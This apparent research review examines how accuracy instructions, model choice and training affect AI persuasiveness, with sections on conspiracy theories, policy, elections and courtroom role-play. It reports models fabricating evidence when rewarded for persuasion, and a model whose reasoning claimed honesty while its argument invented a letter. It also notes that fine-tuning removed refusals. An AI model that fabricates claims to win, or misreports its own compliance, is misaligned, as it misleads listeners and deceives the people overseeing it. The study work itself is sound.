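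There seems to be no published experiment on how either rule affects people's beliefs. Giannouris and colleagues tried a safeguard in the prompt as a first example and left a proper comparison of remedies for later work. Their main scores describe the text of a summary, so even a large improvement would not show how much less the summary misleads readers. The longer prompt that Wei and colleagues gave their prosecutor model covers slightly more than individual claims, because it also bans misstating the burden of proof. A similar ban would forbid a model from arguing that a conspiracy theory should be accepted until someone disproves it, but the model could still state the three facts about 7 World Trade Center.

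Some evidence from outside persuasion suggests that a short instruction about omissions would only partly work. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) studies models that leave out information a user needs for a decision because they have stored notes about the user's preferences. Across five models, such information was missing about 40% of the time on average, and a one-line instruction reduced this to 31%. Silent omissions, in which the model doesn't admit that anything is missing, fell much more, from 30% to 5%. So the instruction mostly got the models to admit that they had left information out, rather than to include it.

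A two-stage procedure, in which the model decided what it had to say before how to say it, reduced the missing information further, to 21%. A persuasive model could likewise list the important facts on both sides before writing its argument. The improvement might be smaller, though, because a persuasive model would have a stronger reason to omit facts than one that only tailors its answers to its user.

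Measuring success would also be harder than it is for accuracy. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) treats paltering as a category of model output, alongside empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers and unverified claims. To identify paltering, a rater has to decide which missing facts matter and what a listener would conclude without them. When Jones and colleagues had raters classify persuaders' statements, the raters agreed least about what counted as misleading. It may be better to test listeners by asking them afterwards whether a plane hit the building and whether the building had been on fire, then giving them the missing answer and measuring how far their belief moves.

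### Whether the lost persuasion is a cost

For almost anyone who isn't trying to spread a conspiracy theory, losing 62% of the effect is the purpose of the instruction. Most of the lost persuasion was towards falsehoods, while persuasion away from them largely survived. There may be exceptions, since some conspiracy theories turn out to be true and others, such as the laboratory origin of COVID-19, are still unresolved. A model arguing truthfully for one of those should at least have more evidence to use.

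The accuracy instruction would hinder someone who wants the model to argue for a false conclusion, but that person may also write the prompt. They can then delete the instruction or replace it with permission to invent. Costello and colleagues present the instruction as a proof of concept, not as protection against determined misuse. It is more useful to an operator who doesn't want to mislead anyone but whose model may end up arguing for something false, perhaps because a customer chose the topic.

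That operator, unlike someone selling persuasion, should treat any remaining effect as a failure. The average of 4.55 points understates the problem because it includes conversations in which the model switched sides. When the model argued for the theory, it moved people about 7.8 points towards it, roughly two-thirds as far as a model allowed to make things up.

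## The cost when the position is not false

Campaigns, charities and companies mostly argue for positions that are neither true nor false, such as that Britain should spend more on railways or that one candidate would make the better president. A model can usually argue either side truthfully, so an accuracy instruction is unlikely to make it switch sides. Side-switching accounted for about half of the lost persuasion in the conspiracy experiments. On a policy question, the model only has to give up its false claims, and how much persuasion it loses depends on how much those claims were adding and what replaces them.

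No published experiment seems to have measured this cost directly, by randomly assigning people to a model with or without an accuracy instruction on a policy question or an election. A few come close. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) randomly varied the prompt in conversations about the minimum wage and about college tuition for immigrants without legal status, but it tested the information prompt, not an accuracy instruction. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued against people's misconceptions about economics under an instruction not to fabricate evidence. Every participant's model had that instruction, so the study had no comparison group without it.

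The same problem affects an experiment by Lin and colleagues on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise and regulate psychedelic drugs. They let the model choose its own techniques but told it to "make sure not to make false or inaccurate statements". Its claims had a median accuracy score of 90 out of 100, and the two sides scored within about a point of each other. So a model can argue both sides of a policy question fairly accurately under an accuracy instruction. It is unclear whether the instruction caused this, because the prompt also asked for brief replies, ideally under 200 words, which leave less room for doubtful claims.

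The debunking half of the conspiracy experiments, where the model had plenty of true evidence to use, comes closest to measuring how much an accuracy instruction reduces persuasion when the position is not false. Persuasion was 1.9 points lower with the instruction, a difference that was not statistically significant. For policy questions, there is only indirect evidence.

### Whether false claims persuade better than true ones

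A simple equation separates the two things that matter. Let $N$ be the number of checkable claims in a conversation and $F$ the number of those that are false. The attitude change is then

$$P = a + bN + cF$$

where $a$ is the effect of a conversation without any checkable claims, $b$ is what each claim adds, and $c$ is the extra amount a claim adds if it is false. A model that drops a false claim loses $b + c$. If it replaces the false claim with a true one, $N$ stays the same and it loses only $c$.

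The most direct evidence on $c$ comes from the 2025 political study, in which Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, to use fabricated information. With this instruction, the model moved people 0.73 points less than it did with the standard information prompt. The difference was not significant (p = 0.157), and the p-value implies an interval from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 0.3. So there is no sign that telling the model to fabricate made it more persuasive.

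The experiment can't rule out a sizeable benefit from false claims, because the order raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. If persuasion rises in proportion to that share, a persuasive gain of 0.3 points from this increase would become more than 3 points at a share of 30%, the level the researchers found in the conversations built for maximum persuasion.

Hackenburg and colleagues also fitted an equation very close to the one above. For every combination of model, prompt and training, they tried to predict the average attitude change from the average number of claims and the average number of inaccurate claims. The estimate of $c$ was not significantly greater than zero in any of the three experiments.

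This suggests that false claims still persuade people, but no better than true ones, so each adds about $b$. The estimate of $c$ is also likely to be imprecise, because the combinations that produced more claims tended to produce more false ones too, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten UK policy positions with either a person or a model using the information prompt, and weren't told which. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about something non-political.

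The human persuaders included ordinary survey workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models moved people 13.9 points on average in the first two experiments. The best-performing human group, debaters who had practised against the model that beat them, moved people 9.7 points.

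Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion ($R^2 = 0.89$). The number of accurate claims explained 75%. If listeners had ignored false claims, the number of accurate claims should have predicted persuasion better, so the false claims seem to have persuaded people too.

I would not lean on that gap very hard, though, with only 13 groups behind it.

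Any errors the fact-checker made also affect the count of accurate claims, and they would weaken the link between that count and persuasion even if only true claims affected persuasion.

The participants were poor judges of accuracy. After the conversation, they rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared those ratings with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate and found that the two were almost uncorrelated (0.05). Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

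If listeners can't tell true claims from false ones, being accurate doesn't make a model more credible to them, but a true claim should persuade them about as well as the false one it replaces. This applies to a single conversation with a stranger. False claims could hurt a campaign later if its opponents and local journalists check them, which these experiments don't measure.

### The cost of saying less

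If the model drops its false claims without replacing them, the important number is $b$. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated it by fitting a line through the average number of claims and the average final attitude for each of their eight prompts. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (interval 0.23 to 0.38).

Removing the inaccurate claims from the average conversation in that study would eliminate about 0.9 of its 5.6 claims and reduce its persuasive effect of 9.4 points by 0.3. In the conversations built for maximum persuasion, it would eliminate 6.75 of 22.5 claims and reduce the effect of 15.9 points by 2.0. These reductions are upper bounds only in the sense that replacing the removed claims with true ones would make the loss smaller. Both depend on the estimate of 0.30 points per claim and would be wrong if it is wrong.

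The researchers randomly assigned prompts, not numbers of claims, and a prompt changes much more than the number of claims. The information prompt may also make a model sound more expert or answer objections more directly than a prompt that asks for stories or moral appeals. If so, some of the 0.30 comes from those other changes, and removing a claim would reduce persuasion by less than that.

The line is also fitted to few prompts, one of which produced far more claims than the rest. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but its interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99. A straight line also implies that the thirtieth claim adds as much to persuasion as the first, which seems unlikely.

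The error could also go the other way. A model may be most likely to make up a figure where one would most help its argument. An invented saving of two billion pounds probably makes a proposal more persuasive than the correct date of a parliamentary vote does, but the slope gives them equal weight. An accuracy instruction could also make the model hedge its true claims, which would reduce persuasion without changing the count.

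Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this more directly in their 2026 study by restricting how much a model could say while keeping the same persuasion strategy. Normally, the models replied almost instantly with messages averaging 294 words. When restricted, they wrote about 55 words and took 92 seconds, roughly matching the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Persuasion fell by 4.2 points (interval 2.8 to 5.5), and the models no longer had an advantage over the debaters.

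Participants stayed for about the same number of turns with both versions, so early departures don't explain why the restricted models were less persuasive. The minute-and-a-half wait for each short message may have contributed, but the ratings suggest that information mattered more. Scores for the strength of the arguments and for how much people learned each fell by about 11.8 points, compared with 6.8 for feeling understood and 6.4 for enjoyment.

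Even if the missing claims explain the whole loss, it comes to 4.2 points for 25 claims, or 0.17 points each, a little over half the earlier slope. Alternatively, each halving of the number of claims might cost the same amount. Going from 37 claims to 12 is about 1.6 halvings, so each would cost 2.6 points, and a model that drops a share $s$ of its claims would lose

$$2.6 \times \log_2 \frac{1}{1-s}$$

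points. The table applies all three assumptions to a model that drops its inaccurate claims and adds nothing. The last row uses the figures for Grok-3, the least accurate model in the 2025 comparison.

| Conversation | Claims dropped | Loss at 0.30 per claim | Loss at 0.17 per claim | Loss at 2.6 per halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.9 of 5.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Built for maximum persuasion | 6.8 of 22.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
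| Grok-3 with the information prompt | 19.5 of 35.3 | 5.8 | 3.3 | 3.0 |

In the first two rows, the loss is at most 2 points under either assumption. It becomes large only for a model that gets about half of its claims wrong, and for anyone deploying such a model, those errors are a bigger problem than the lost persuasion.

The loss may also shrink with time. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Nobody seems to have tested whether the persuasion that came from false claims fades at the same rate, but if it does, a loss of 2.0 points on the day of the conversation would be about 0.3 points at the follow-up.

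These sums don't transfer easily to efforts to get people to act. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade participants to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, using concrete facts about what donations achieve. It raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. But Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action. A charity might therefore lose less by dropping claims than the attitude results suggest, provided the few facts it relies on are true.

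### Election campaigns with and without facts

The election experiments by Lin and colleagues show what happens when a model stops using facts altogether. In their standard prompt for Canada and Poland, they told the model to be "subtle, positive, respectful, and fact-based" in arguing for one of the two main candidates, but did not explicitly forbid false claims. Nature Asia (2025) quotes a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who wrote that the models spread inaccuracies "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". That goes further than the Canadian and Polish wording, but fairly describes the prompt for the Massachusetts ballot measure.

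The no-facts prompt instructed the model to keep its arguments general and to avoid reasoning, counterevidence, critical thinking and specific facts about the candidate. In one message, the model compared Mark Carney to a ship's captain in turbulent waters, then to a skilled gardener tending the economy.

These are the average accuracy scores, out of 100, implied by the researchers' regressions:

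| Candidate the model supported | Fact-based prompt | No-facts prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Carney (Canada, centre-left) | 81.8 | 79.5 |
| Pierre Poilievre (Canada, right) | 79.5 | 72.3 |
| Rafał Trzaskowski (Poland, centre) | 81.7 | 80.2 |
| Karol Nawrocki (Poland, right) | 75.4 | 75.0 |

Avoiding facts didn't make the models more accurate. In Canada, it lowered their accuracy scores by 4.7 points on average, perhaps because vague praise such as "a proven track record" is still a claim, just one without evidence.

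The difference between the sides was much larger in the US presidential election, where the model supporting Donald Trump scored 22.5 points lower than the one supporting Kamala Harris. Most of the gap came early in the conversation. The regression estimates are about 53 for Trump and 88 for Harris in the first messages, and about 83 and 92 in the fourth.

A biased fact-checker could produce a gap like this, so Lin and colleagues showed 80 of the statements, with the checker's verdicts, to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans. On average, this politically balanced group agreed with the verdict on every statement. That is reassuring, but people may be inclined to accept a confident verdict they see first. The gap also appeared when the researchers had 12 other models write opening messages.

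Because of this gap, an accuracy instruction might reduce persuasion more for one campaign than for the other. If the models dropped their false claims, the one supporting Trump would have to drop more and would probably lose more of its persuasive effect. This difference may not be inevitable, since the models arguing about the ballot measure were about equally accurate on both sides.

Scientific American reports that the models were less persuasive when they didn't use evidence. The effect on votes was less consistent. After a conversation with the model supporting Poilievre, the share of participants who said they would vote for him rose by 7.2 percentage points with the fact-based prompt, but only 2.5 with the no-facts prompt. The prompt made no significant difference to the vote for Carney or for either Polish candidate, but the margins of error were several points wide.

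The worst case is roughly the Poilievre result, in which the model kept about a third of its persuasive effect after losing its true facts and reasoned arguments along with the false ones. An accuracy instruction that removes only false claims should reduce persuasion far less. However, a cautious model might respond by avoiding specifics altogether, and it would then lose much of the persuasion its true facts had provided.

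### Replacing false claims or dropping them

Whether a model can replace its false claims with true ones depends partly on how many it has to replace. David Rand, a senior author of both the 2025 political study and the election study, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that a model asked for enough facts will eventually run out of good ones and start using worse ones. The model would have to find about one true replacement in the average political conversation and about seven in a conversation built for maximum persuasion. Even seven doesn't seem like many for a subject such as rail investment or child benefit.

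The model should therefore lose almost no persuasiveness if it replaces its false claims with equally relevant true ones. If it drops them instead, it will probably lose between 1 and 2 points in a conversation full of claims and less than 1 in an ordinary one. It could lose considerably more if it becomes vague.

To tell these outcomes apart, researchers would need to count the checkable claims per conversation, and the share that are false, with and without the accuracy instruction. For example, a model might make 22 claims without the instruction, 7 of them false. If it still makes about 22 with the instruction and nearly all are true, it is replacing the false claims with true ones. If it makes 15, it is dropping the false ones. If it makes only 5, it has become less specific and is leaving out true claims as well.

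Counting claims would be much cheaper than measuring the loss of persuasion, because it needs only conversations, and a second model could play the participant in a first test. By the same rough calculation as for the conspiracy experiments, detecting a loss of 2 points in persuasion would take about 1,000 to 1,800 people per version of the prompt, and detecting a loss of 0.3 points would take at least 45,000.

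Counting claims can't show whether the new ones are as convincing as the old ones, so researchers would still need to measure attitude change in people. They could do this by running the three-arm experiment proposed earlier on policy questions and counting the claims in each group. If the accuracy instruction lowered persuasion while the number of claims stayed the same, either the false claims had been more persuasive than the true ones that replaced them, or the instruction had changed something else, such as how confidently the model argued.

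## Differences between model families

The evidence on how an accuracy instruction affects persuasion comes mainly from one model, GPT-4o. A company choosing between developers also needs to know how much the results depend on the model. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of their conspiracy paper, adds a fourth experiment with four newer models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and xAI's Grok 4.

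The study randomly assigned 1,272 Americans to one of the models and to a side of the argument. Each model had its developer's default safety settings and the same prompt. The prompt instructed the model to make the most compelling case it could, argue as a confident expert, and persist if the participant pushed it off topic. It also allowed the model to invent evidence.

These are the results for models ordered to argue that the conspiracy theory was true:

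| Model | Attempt rate | False-claim share | Belief change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 (19.9 to 26.4) |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 (17.2 to 24.5) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 (11.1 to 21.2) |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 (−17.4 to −10.6) |

The attempt rate is the share of conversations in which the model argued for its assigned side. The false-claim share covers only claims that support that side. The Gemini row mixes two versions because Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro during the experiment. As in the earlier conspiracy experiments, there was no control group, but any general drift in the ratings should affect all four models about equally.

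### Permission to lie and orders to be accurate

This experiment tests what models do when allowed to lie, not how well they follow an instruction to be accurate. The two tests could even rank the models in opposite orders. A model that does whatever its prompt says would make up claims freely here, but stop if told to. A model with a low share of false claims may have ignored the permission to lie, which is only weak evidence that it would follow a different instruction.

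Costello and colleagues gave their accuracy instruction only to GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured attitude change with models from several developers, but their information prompt doesn't mention truth. None of these experiments shows whether the same accuracy instruction would reduce persuasion equally in every model family.

### A model that switched sides

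GPT-5.2 refused outright in 15.6% of the conversations and argued against the conspiracy theory in 62.5%. Using the model to spread such a theory would, on average, have reduced belief in it.

The averages give a rough estimate of how persuasive GPT-5.2 was when it switched sides and argued against the theory, as it did in 62.5% of conversations. If belief stayed the same when it refused or argued for the theory, the conversations where it switched sides must have lowered belief by about 22 points to produce an average fall of 14.0. The other models had similar effects when told to argue against a theory, lowering belief by 17.1 points for Claude, 18.5 for Grok and 25.3 for Gemini. If GPT-5.2 did raise belief when it argued for a theory, it must have lowered belief by more than 22 points when it switched sides.

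GPT-5.2's false-claim share of 3.6% is close to the 5.9% that GPT-4o reached with the accuracy instruction. But GPT-4o argued for the theory in 85% of its conversations, while GPT-5.2 mostly didn't. The 3.6% is probably also based on fewer claims, because a model that mostly opposes a theory makes few claims in support of it.

When a model switched sides in these experiments, it usually moved people towards the truth. An automatic fact-checker rated 91% of the participants' theories as false and 2% as true. A company promoting a contested but defensible position has more reason to worry about a model that may argue against that position. The experiment didn't include ordinary policy questions, so it can't show how often that would happen.

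### Arguing a side and making things up

Of the four models, Claude argued for the theory most often, but its false-claim share was about half that of Grok or Gemini, and only GPT-5.2 had a lower share. A model that is more willing to argue a side is therefore not necessarily more willing to fabricate.

Claude still often made false claims. Conversations in these experiments typically contained 10 to 20 checkable claims supporting the assigned side. With that many claims, Claude would make 4 to 8 false ones per conversation and Gemini 9 to 18.

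The count of false claims includes direct statements of the theory as well as the evidence offered for it. A model that keeps repeating that airlines spray chemicals on the population can therefore add a false claim each time without inventing anything new. Some of the gap between Claude and the other two models could come from how bluntly each stated its conclusion. To measure fabrication, researchers would have to separate statements of the theory from the supporting evidence, then check whether the studies, documents and witnesses in that evidence exist.

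### Whether the more accurate models persuaded better

Among the three models that usually argued their side, Claude made the fewest false claims and raised belief most, while Gemini made the most false claims and raised belief least. This pattern is not enough to conclude that accuracy leaves persuasiveness unchanged or increases it.

The estimates of these differences are not very precise. Based on a rough calculation from the published intervals, Claude leads Grok by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.6 to 7.2, so the two may be equally persuasive. Claude's lead over Gemini is 7.1 points (1.1 to 13.1), which is harder to attribute to chance.

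Part of Claude's lead over Gemini is due to Gemini arguing for the theory less often. If belief fell by 14.4 points whenever a model didn't argue for the theory, as it did with GPT-4o under the accuracy instruction, the gap would shrink to about 4 points. Gemini would have raised belief by about 20.3 points when it did argue for the theory, and Claude by 24.4.

GPT-4o doesn't fit the pattern. In the second conspiracy experiment, it had the same permission to invent and argued for the theory in 97% of conversations. Only 22.8% of its claims were false, a much lower share than Claude's, but it raised belief by just 11.9 points, about half as much as Claude did. Many factors other than accuracy could explain the smaller effect. GPT-4o is an older model, its participants were about 11 years older on average, and it wrote roughly 1,250 words per conversation, compared with 2,580 for the four newer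 models.

Another possibility is that Claude is more persuasive in general, but that doesn't explain why its ranking changed with the task. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently their best-performing model on policy issues, where it had no permission to make things up. However, when the models were told to argue against conspiracy theories, Claude had the smallest effect of the three and Gemini had the largest.

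The comparison can't isolate the effect of accuracy on persuasion because it covers so few models and they differ in so many ways. It does show that a large persuasive effect doesn't require a very high share of false claims, since Claude made far fewer false claims than Grok and persuaded at least about as well.

The models also differed less in how they affected people's willingness to post in favour of the theory. Costello and colleagues had participants write a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and rate how likely they were to share it. After a conversation with a model told to promote the theory, the share of people who would publicly post in its favour rose by 8.8 percentage points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and about 4 with Gemini. None of these increases was statistically significant, though the first two came close. With GPT-5.2, the share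 fell by 20.8 points.

The models that raised private belief by 16 to 23 points had a much weaker effect on what people were willing to say in public. This is somewhat reassuring, but the posts were hypothetical, and people can act on a belief without posting about it.

### Accuracy on policy questions

Families also differ in accuracy when nobody has allowed them to lie. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro across their experiments. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

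The human persuaders are a useful benchmark because campaigns already rely on people, who also make mistakes and present facts selectively. If a campaign replaces canvassers with a model, its messages could become more accurate or much less accurate, depending on the model.

The 2025 political study found a similar spread, with Grok-3 far less accurate than GPT-4.5 under the same information prompt. The prompt did not permit either model to make up facts, so the differences between families can't all be due to how readily models act on such permission.

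The 2026 study also provides some evidence on how consistently models follow a secondary instruction while persuading. In the condition that limited message length, the researchers wanted messages to average 51 words, about the length the debaters wrote. Stating a length in the prompt wasn't enough, because some models regularly wrote too much and others too little.

Each model received a new word target every day, based on its average so far. For example, a model that had averaged 61 words over the first half of its conversations would get a target of 41 for the second half, to bring its overall average to 51. Different families therefore needed different instructions to produce the same behaviour.

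An accuracy instruction may have the same problem. If it cuts one model's share of false claims from 30% to 5% but another's only from 30% to 25%, comparing how much less persuasive each became would be misleading, because the second model has barely changed what it says. Researchers could adjust the wording for each model, as they did with length, but checking facts is slower and less exact than counting words.

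### Attempt rates across topics

Most comparisons between model families measure only whether a model will argue for its assigned side. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test for this, the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which Costello and colleagues later used to calculate attempt rates.

The test uses GPT-4o instead of human participants to play a user who doubts a statement, with a starting belief between 0 and 20 out of 100. The model under test is told to persuade that user and writes three messages. A judge, also GPT-4o, decides whether each message attempts to persuade, and a separate check detects refusals. The 600 statements fall into six categories, ranging from harmless facts to incitement to mass murder. The judge doesn't consider whether the statement is true, so the attempt rate doesn't measure how many false claims a model made.

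On harmless topics, every model always attempted persuasion. On conspiracy theories, only Claude 3.5 Haiku, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B ever refused. The models differed more on topics that almost everyone considers harmful. GPT-4o attempted persuasion on more than half of these, and Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 30%, while o3, o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet nearly always refused. Models from the same developer, sometimes released together, could behave quite differently.

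The choice of judge adds some uncertainty. Kowal and colleagues had five different models judge the same GPT-4o conversations on harmful topics. The attempt rates ranged from 56% to 65%, and from 57% to 74% when Gemini 2.5 Pro played the user. Differences between judges could therefore explain a nine-point gap, like the one between Claude and Gemini in the conspiracy experiment, but GPT-5.2's gap of more than 65 points is far too large for that.

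Those models are now old. A February follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), found that newer GPT and Claude models almost never tried to persuade people on extreme topics such as radicalisation. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any such request, without any special technique to get around its safeguards.

In the experiment by Costello and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 promoted a conspiracy theory slightly more often than Gemini 3 Pro, although the result above would suggest that Claude is much more reluctant to do so. The two studies may have used different versions of Claude, but it is more likely that refusals depend heavily on the topic, since a model can have strict limits on violence but hardly any on false claims about history.

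Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, seem to argue for conspiracies just as readily. In a five-week course project in early 2026, Mutalib Begmuratov tested four of them on 100 conspiracy statements and found attempt rates between 85% and 100%. This was a small, partial replication, but its results are consistent with those for most of the larger models.

### Differences within a family

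Versions of the same model can differ as much as model families do, so a developer's name is a poor guide to a model's behaviour. Kowal and colleagues tested three releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro between March and August 2025. After they reported early results to Google, the newest release attempted persuasion about 50 percentage points less often in two of the most extreme categories. Judging by the February follow-up, this improvement did not last into Gemini 3 Pro.

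OpenAI's models changed in the opposite direction. With the same permission to make things up, GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories in 97% of conversations and GPT-5.2 did so in 21%.

Persuasiveness can change just as quickly, as it did when OpenAI retrained GPT-4o. In what appears to be the same comparison, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a larger change than the institute's statistical models would predict from a hundredfold increase in the computation used for the original training.

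The person deploying a model can change its behaviour too. Kowal and colleagues retrained GPT-4o through OpenAI's own customisation service to stop it refusing, and its refusal rates on the most harmful topics fell from 9–39% to at most 2%. A low attempt rate under default settings therefore helps protect against careless use, but much less against someone willing to retrain the model.

### Choosing among current models

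All four models in the conspiracy experiment now have successors, and a company can't assume the results apply to them. It can't rely on the developers' published rules either. When Kowal and colleagues reviewed those rules in 2025, OpenAI's required a model's factual claims about the world to be correct, Google's prohibited inaccurate output that could cause significant real-world harm, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude didn't mention persuasion directly. OpenAI's rule was the strictest about facts, but GPT-4o readily argued for false conspiracy theories.

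The more recent February follow-up measures models' willingness to argue for extreme positions, not the accuracy of their arguments. For a company that wants a truthful persuader, the relevant figures are how often a model attempts to persuade people on the company's topics and what share of the model's claims are false under the company's accuracy instruction.

It can estimate both without human participants by having a second model play the listener. Suppose it runs 100 conversations with 25 checkable claims each and finds that 10% of the claims are false. If errors occur independently, the margin of error is about 1 percentage point. If they cluster completely, so that each conversation's claims are all true or all false, the margin is about 6 points. Even with the wider margin, the test could detect a gap like the one between Claude and Gemini, but detecting a difference of 2 or 3 points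 would require a much larger test.

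## Accuracy instructions compared with training and steering

A company can train a model further after its developer releases it, using the outcome the company cares about, such as sales, donations or votes. An accuracy instruction then has to withstand both that training and the order to persuade. Wei and colleagues tested whether it does, using their Old Bailey game, in which a checker can count the facts the prosecutor model invents.

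### Persuasion training with an honesty sentence in the prompt

The prosecutors were two small open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the juror was a larger Qwen model. After each of the prosecutor's three arguments, the juror reported the probability that the defendant was guilty. In the main tests, Wei and colleagues told the juror to start at 10% and to change its mind reluctantly. They trained the prosecutors on 1,121 cases and tested them on another 100.

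The training worked by trial and error. The prosecutor played each case several times, and each attempt earned a reward of

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f$$

where $\mu_3 - \mu_0$ is the rise in the juror's belief in guilt over the three rounds and $r_f$ is a small bonus for using the right format. Training then made the prosecutor more likely to argue as it had in its higher-scoring attempts. Nothing in the reward depended on whether the evidence was real, so an invented confession counted for as much as a genuine one that moved the juror equally far.

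Over 100 training steps, the average rise in the juror's belief in guilt grew from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B model. This left the juror about 96% sure of guilt on average. Inventions increased from about 1 per game to more than 6, and the number of different forbidden tactics per game rose by more than a quarter.

The prompt always told the prosecutor to be honest, but that didn't prevent any of this. The instruction may have slowed the increase, but Wei and colleagues didn't train a version without it.

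In one case, two men stood accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After the first round, the juror was 45% sure of their guilt and noted that the prosecutor had no eyewitness to the theft and no confession. In the second round, the trained 4B model produced a confession in one defendant's handwriting and surveillance video from the pub where the men had met, although the court's records end in 1913, before such video existed.

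Inventing evidence is unusually effective in this setup because Wei and colleagues told the juror that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, and the juror couldn't see the list to check. A person might have doubted the video. But participants in the political experiments were also poor at noticing inaccurate claims, so a trusting juror may not be a bad stand-in for a human listener.

A bigger difference is the supply of true evidence. Once the prosecutor has used everything on its list, it can only add to its case by inventing something. A model arguing about rail investment can look for another true fact instead, and false claims on policy questions didn't seem to persuade people better than true ones. Training a model to persuade on such questions might therefore reward invention less.

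Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 courtroom games and compared the juror's final belief when the prosecutor did or didn't use each tactic, adjusting for the case, the model and the type of prompt. Inventing evidence, misrepresenting it and dictating the juror's belief were among the tactics most strongly associated with a higher belief in guilt. Logical argument was also associated with a higher belief, but the reward did not favour it over inventing evidence.

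El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, also found that models became more deceptive when trained to win over simulated audiences, even with explicit instructions to remain truthful. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. In elections, vote share rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. These are relative increases, so the largest could reflect a low starting point.

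### A longer list of rules

Wei and colleagues also tried their longer prompt, which lists permitted and forbidden tactics. Before any persuasion training, it reduced the number of different forbidden tactics per game by only 6.2% for the 4B model and 13.8% for the 8B model. During training, both models quickly went back to the forbidden tactics.

The models seem to have registered the rules. In a trial for an assault on 3 November 1849, the 4B model's reasoning listed the permitted tactics it would use and included the line "No false claims or misrepresentation." The model then presented a threatening letter that was not in the evidence. It dated the letter 1 November, two days before the assault, but described this as a week before, and added that someone had checked the letter against the original estate records.

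An operator who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was following its instructions. Someone has to check the argument itself to find out whether the model did follow them.

### Clean examples and penalties

Because the reward was causing the problem, one way Wei and colleagues tried to change what the model learned was to show it good examples before persuasion training. They had a model play the prosecutor in 200 of the training cases, kept 614 games in which the auditor found no forbidden tactics, and trained the prosecutor to imitate them. The examples came from the prosecutor's own original model in one version and from OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini in another.

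The examples helped more than the tactic list alone, but most of that benefit also faded once the model was rewarded only for persuasion. The models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini still behaved somewhat better than the original models at the same stage of training.

The other approach was to put the rules into the reward:

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f - 0.3\sum_k x_k$$

Here $x_k$ is 1 if the auditor finds forbidden tactic $k$ anywhere in the game and 0 otherwise. Each type of forbidden tactic found therefore reduces the reward by 0.3, so using one helps the prosecutor only if it raises the juror's belief by more than 30 percentage points. Suppose the juror's belief starts at 10%, and the prosecutor could raise it to 90% with an invented confession or 70% with real evidence. Ignoring the format bonus, the reward for the invented confession is 0.8 without the penalty and 0.5 with it.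 The reward for real evidence is 0.6 either way, so the penalty makes honesty the better choice.

These are the reductions in forbidden tactics that Wei and colleagues report:

| Method | Stage | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactic list | Before persuasion training | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| Tactic list and the model's own clean examples | Before persuasion training | 19.2% | 27.2% |
| Tactic list and GPT-5.4-mini's clean examples | Before persuasion training | 45.1% | 16.4% |
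| Tactic list and penalty | After 200 training steps | 56.7% | 55.3% |
| Tactic list, GPT-5.4-mini's examples and penalty | After 200 training steps | 72.1% | 60.5% |

The penalty is the only method in the table whose effect lasted through training, but the models trained with it improved less at persuasion. With the tactic list and the penalty, the shift in the juror's belief grew by 27.3% for the 4B model and 26.0% for the 8B model. If the models started from the same level as with the basic prompt, they would have ended at about 0.62 and 0.47, compared with 0.86 for models trained without a penalty.

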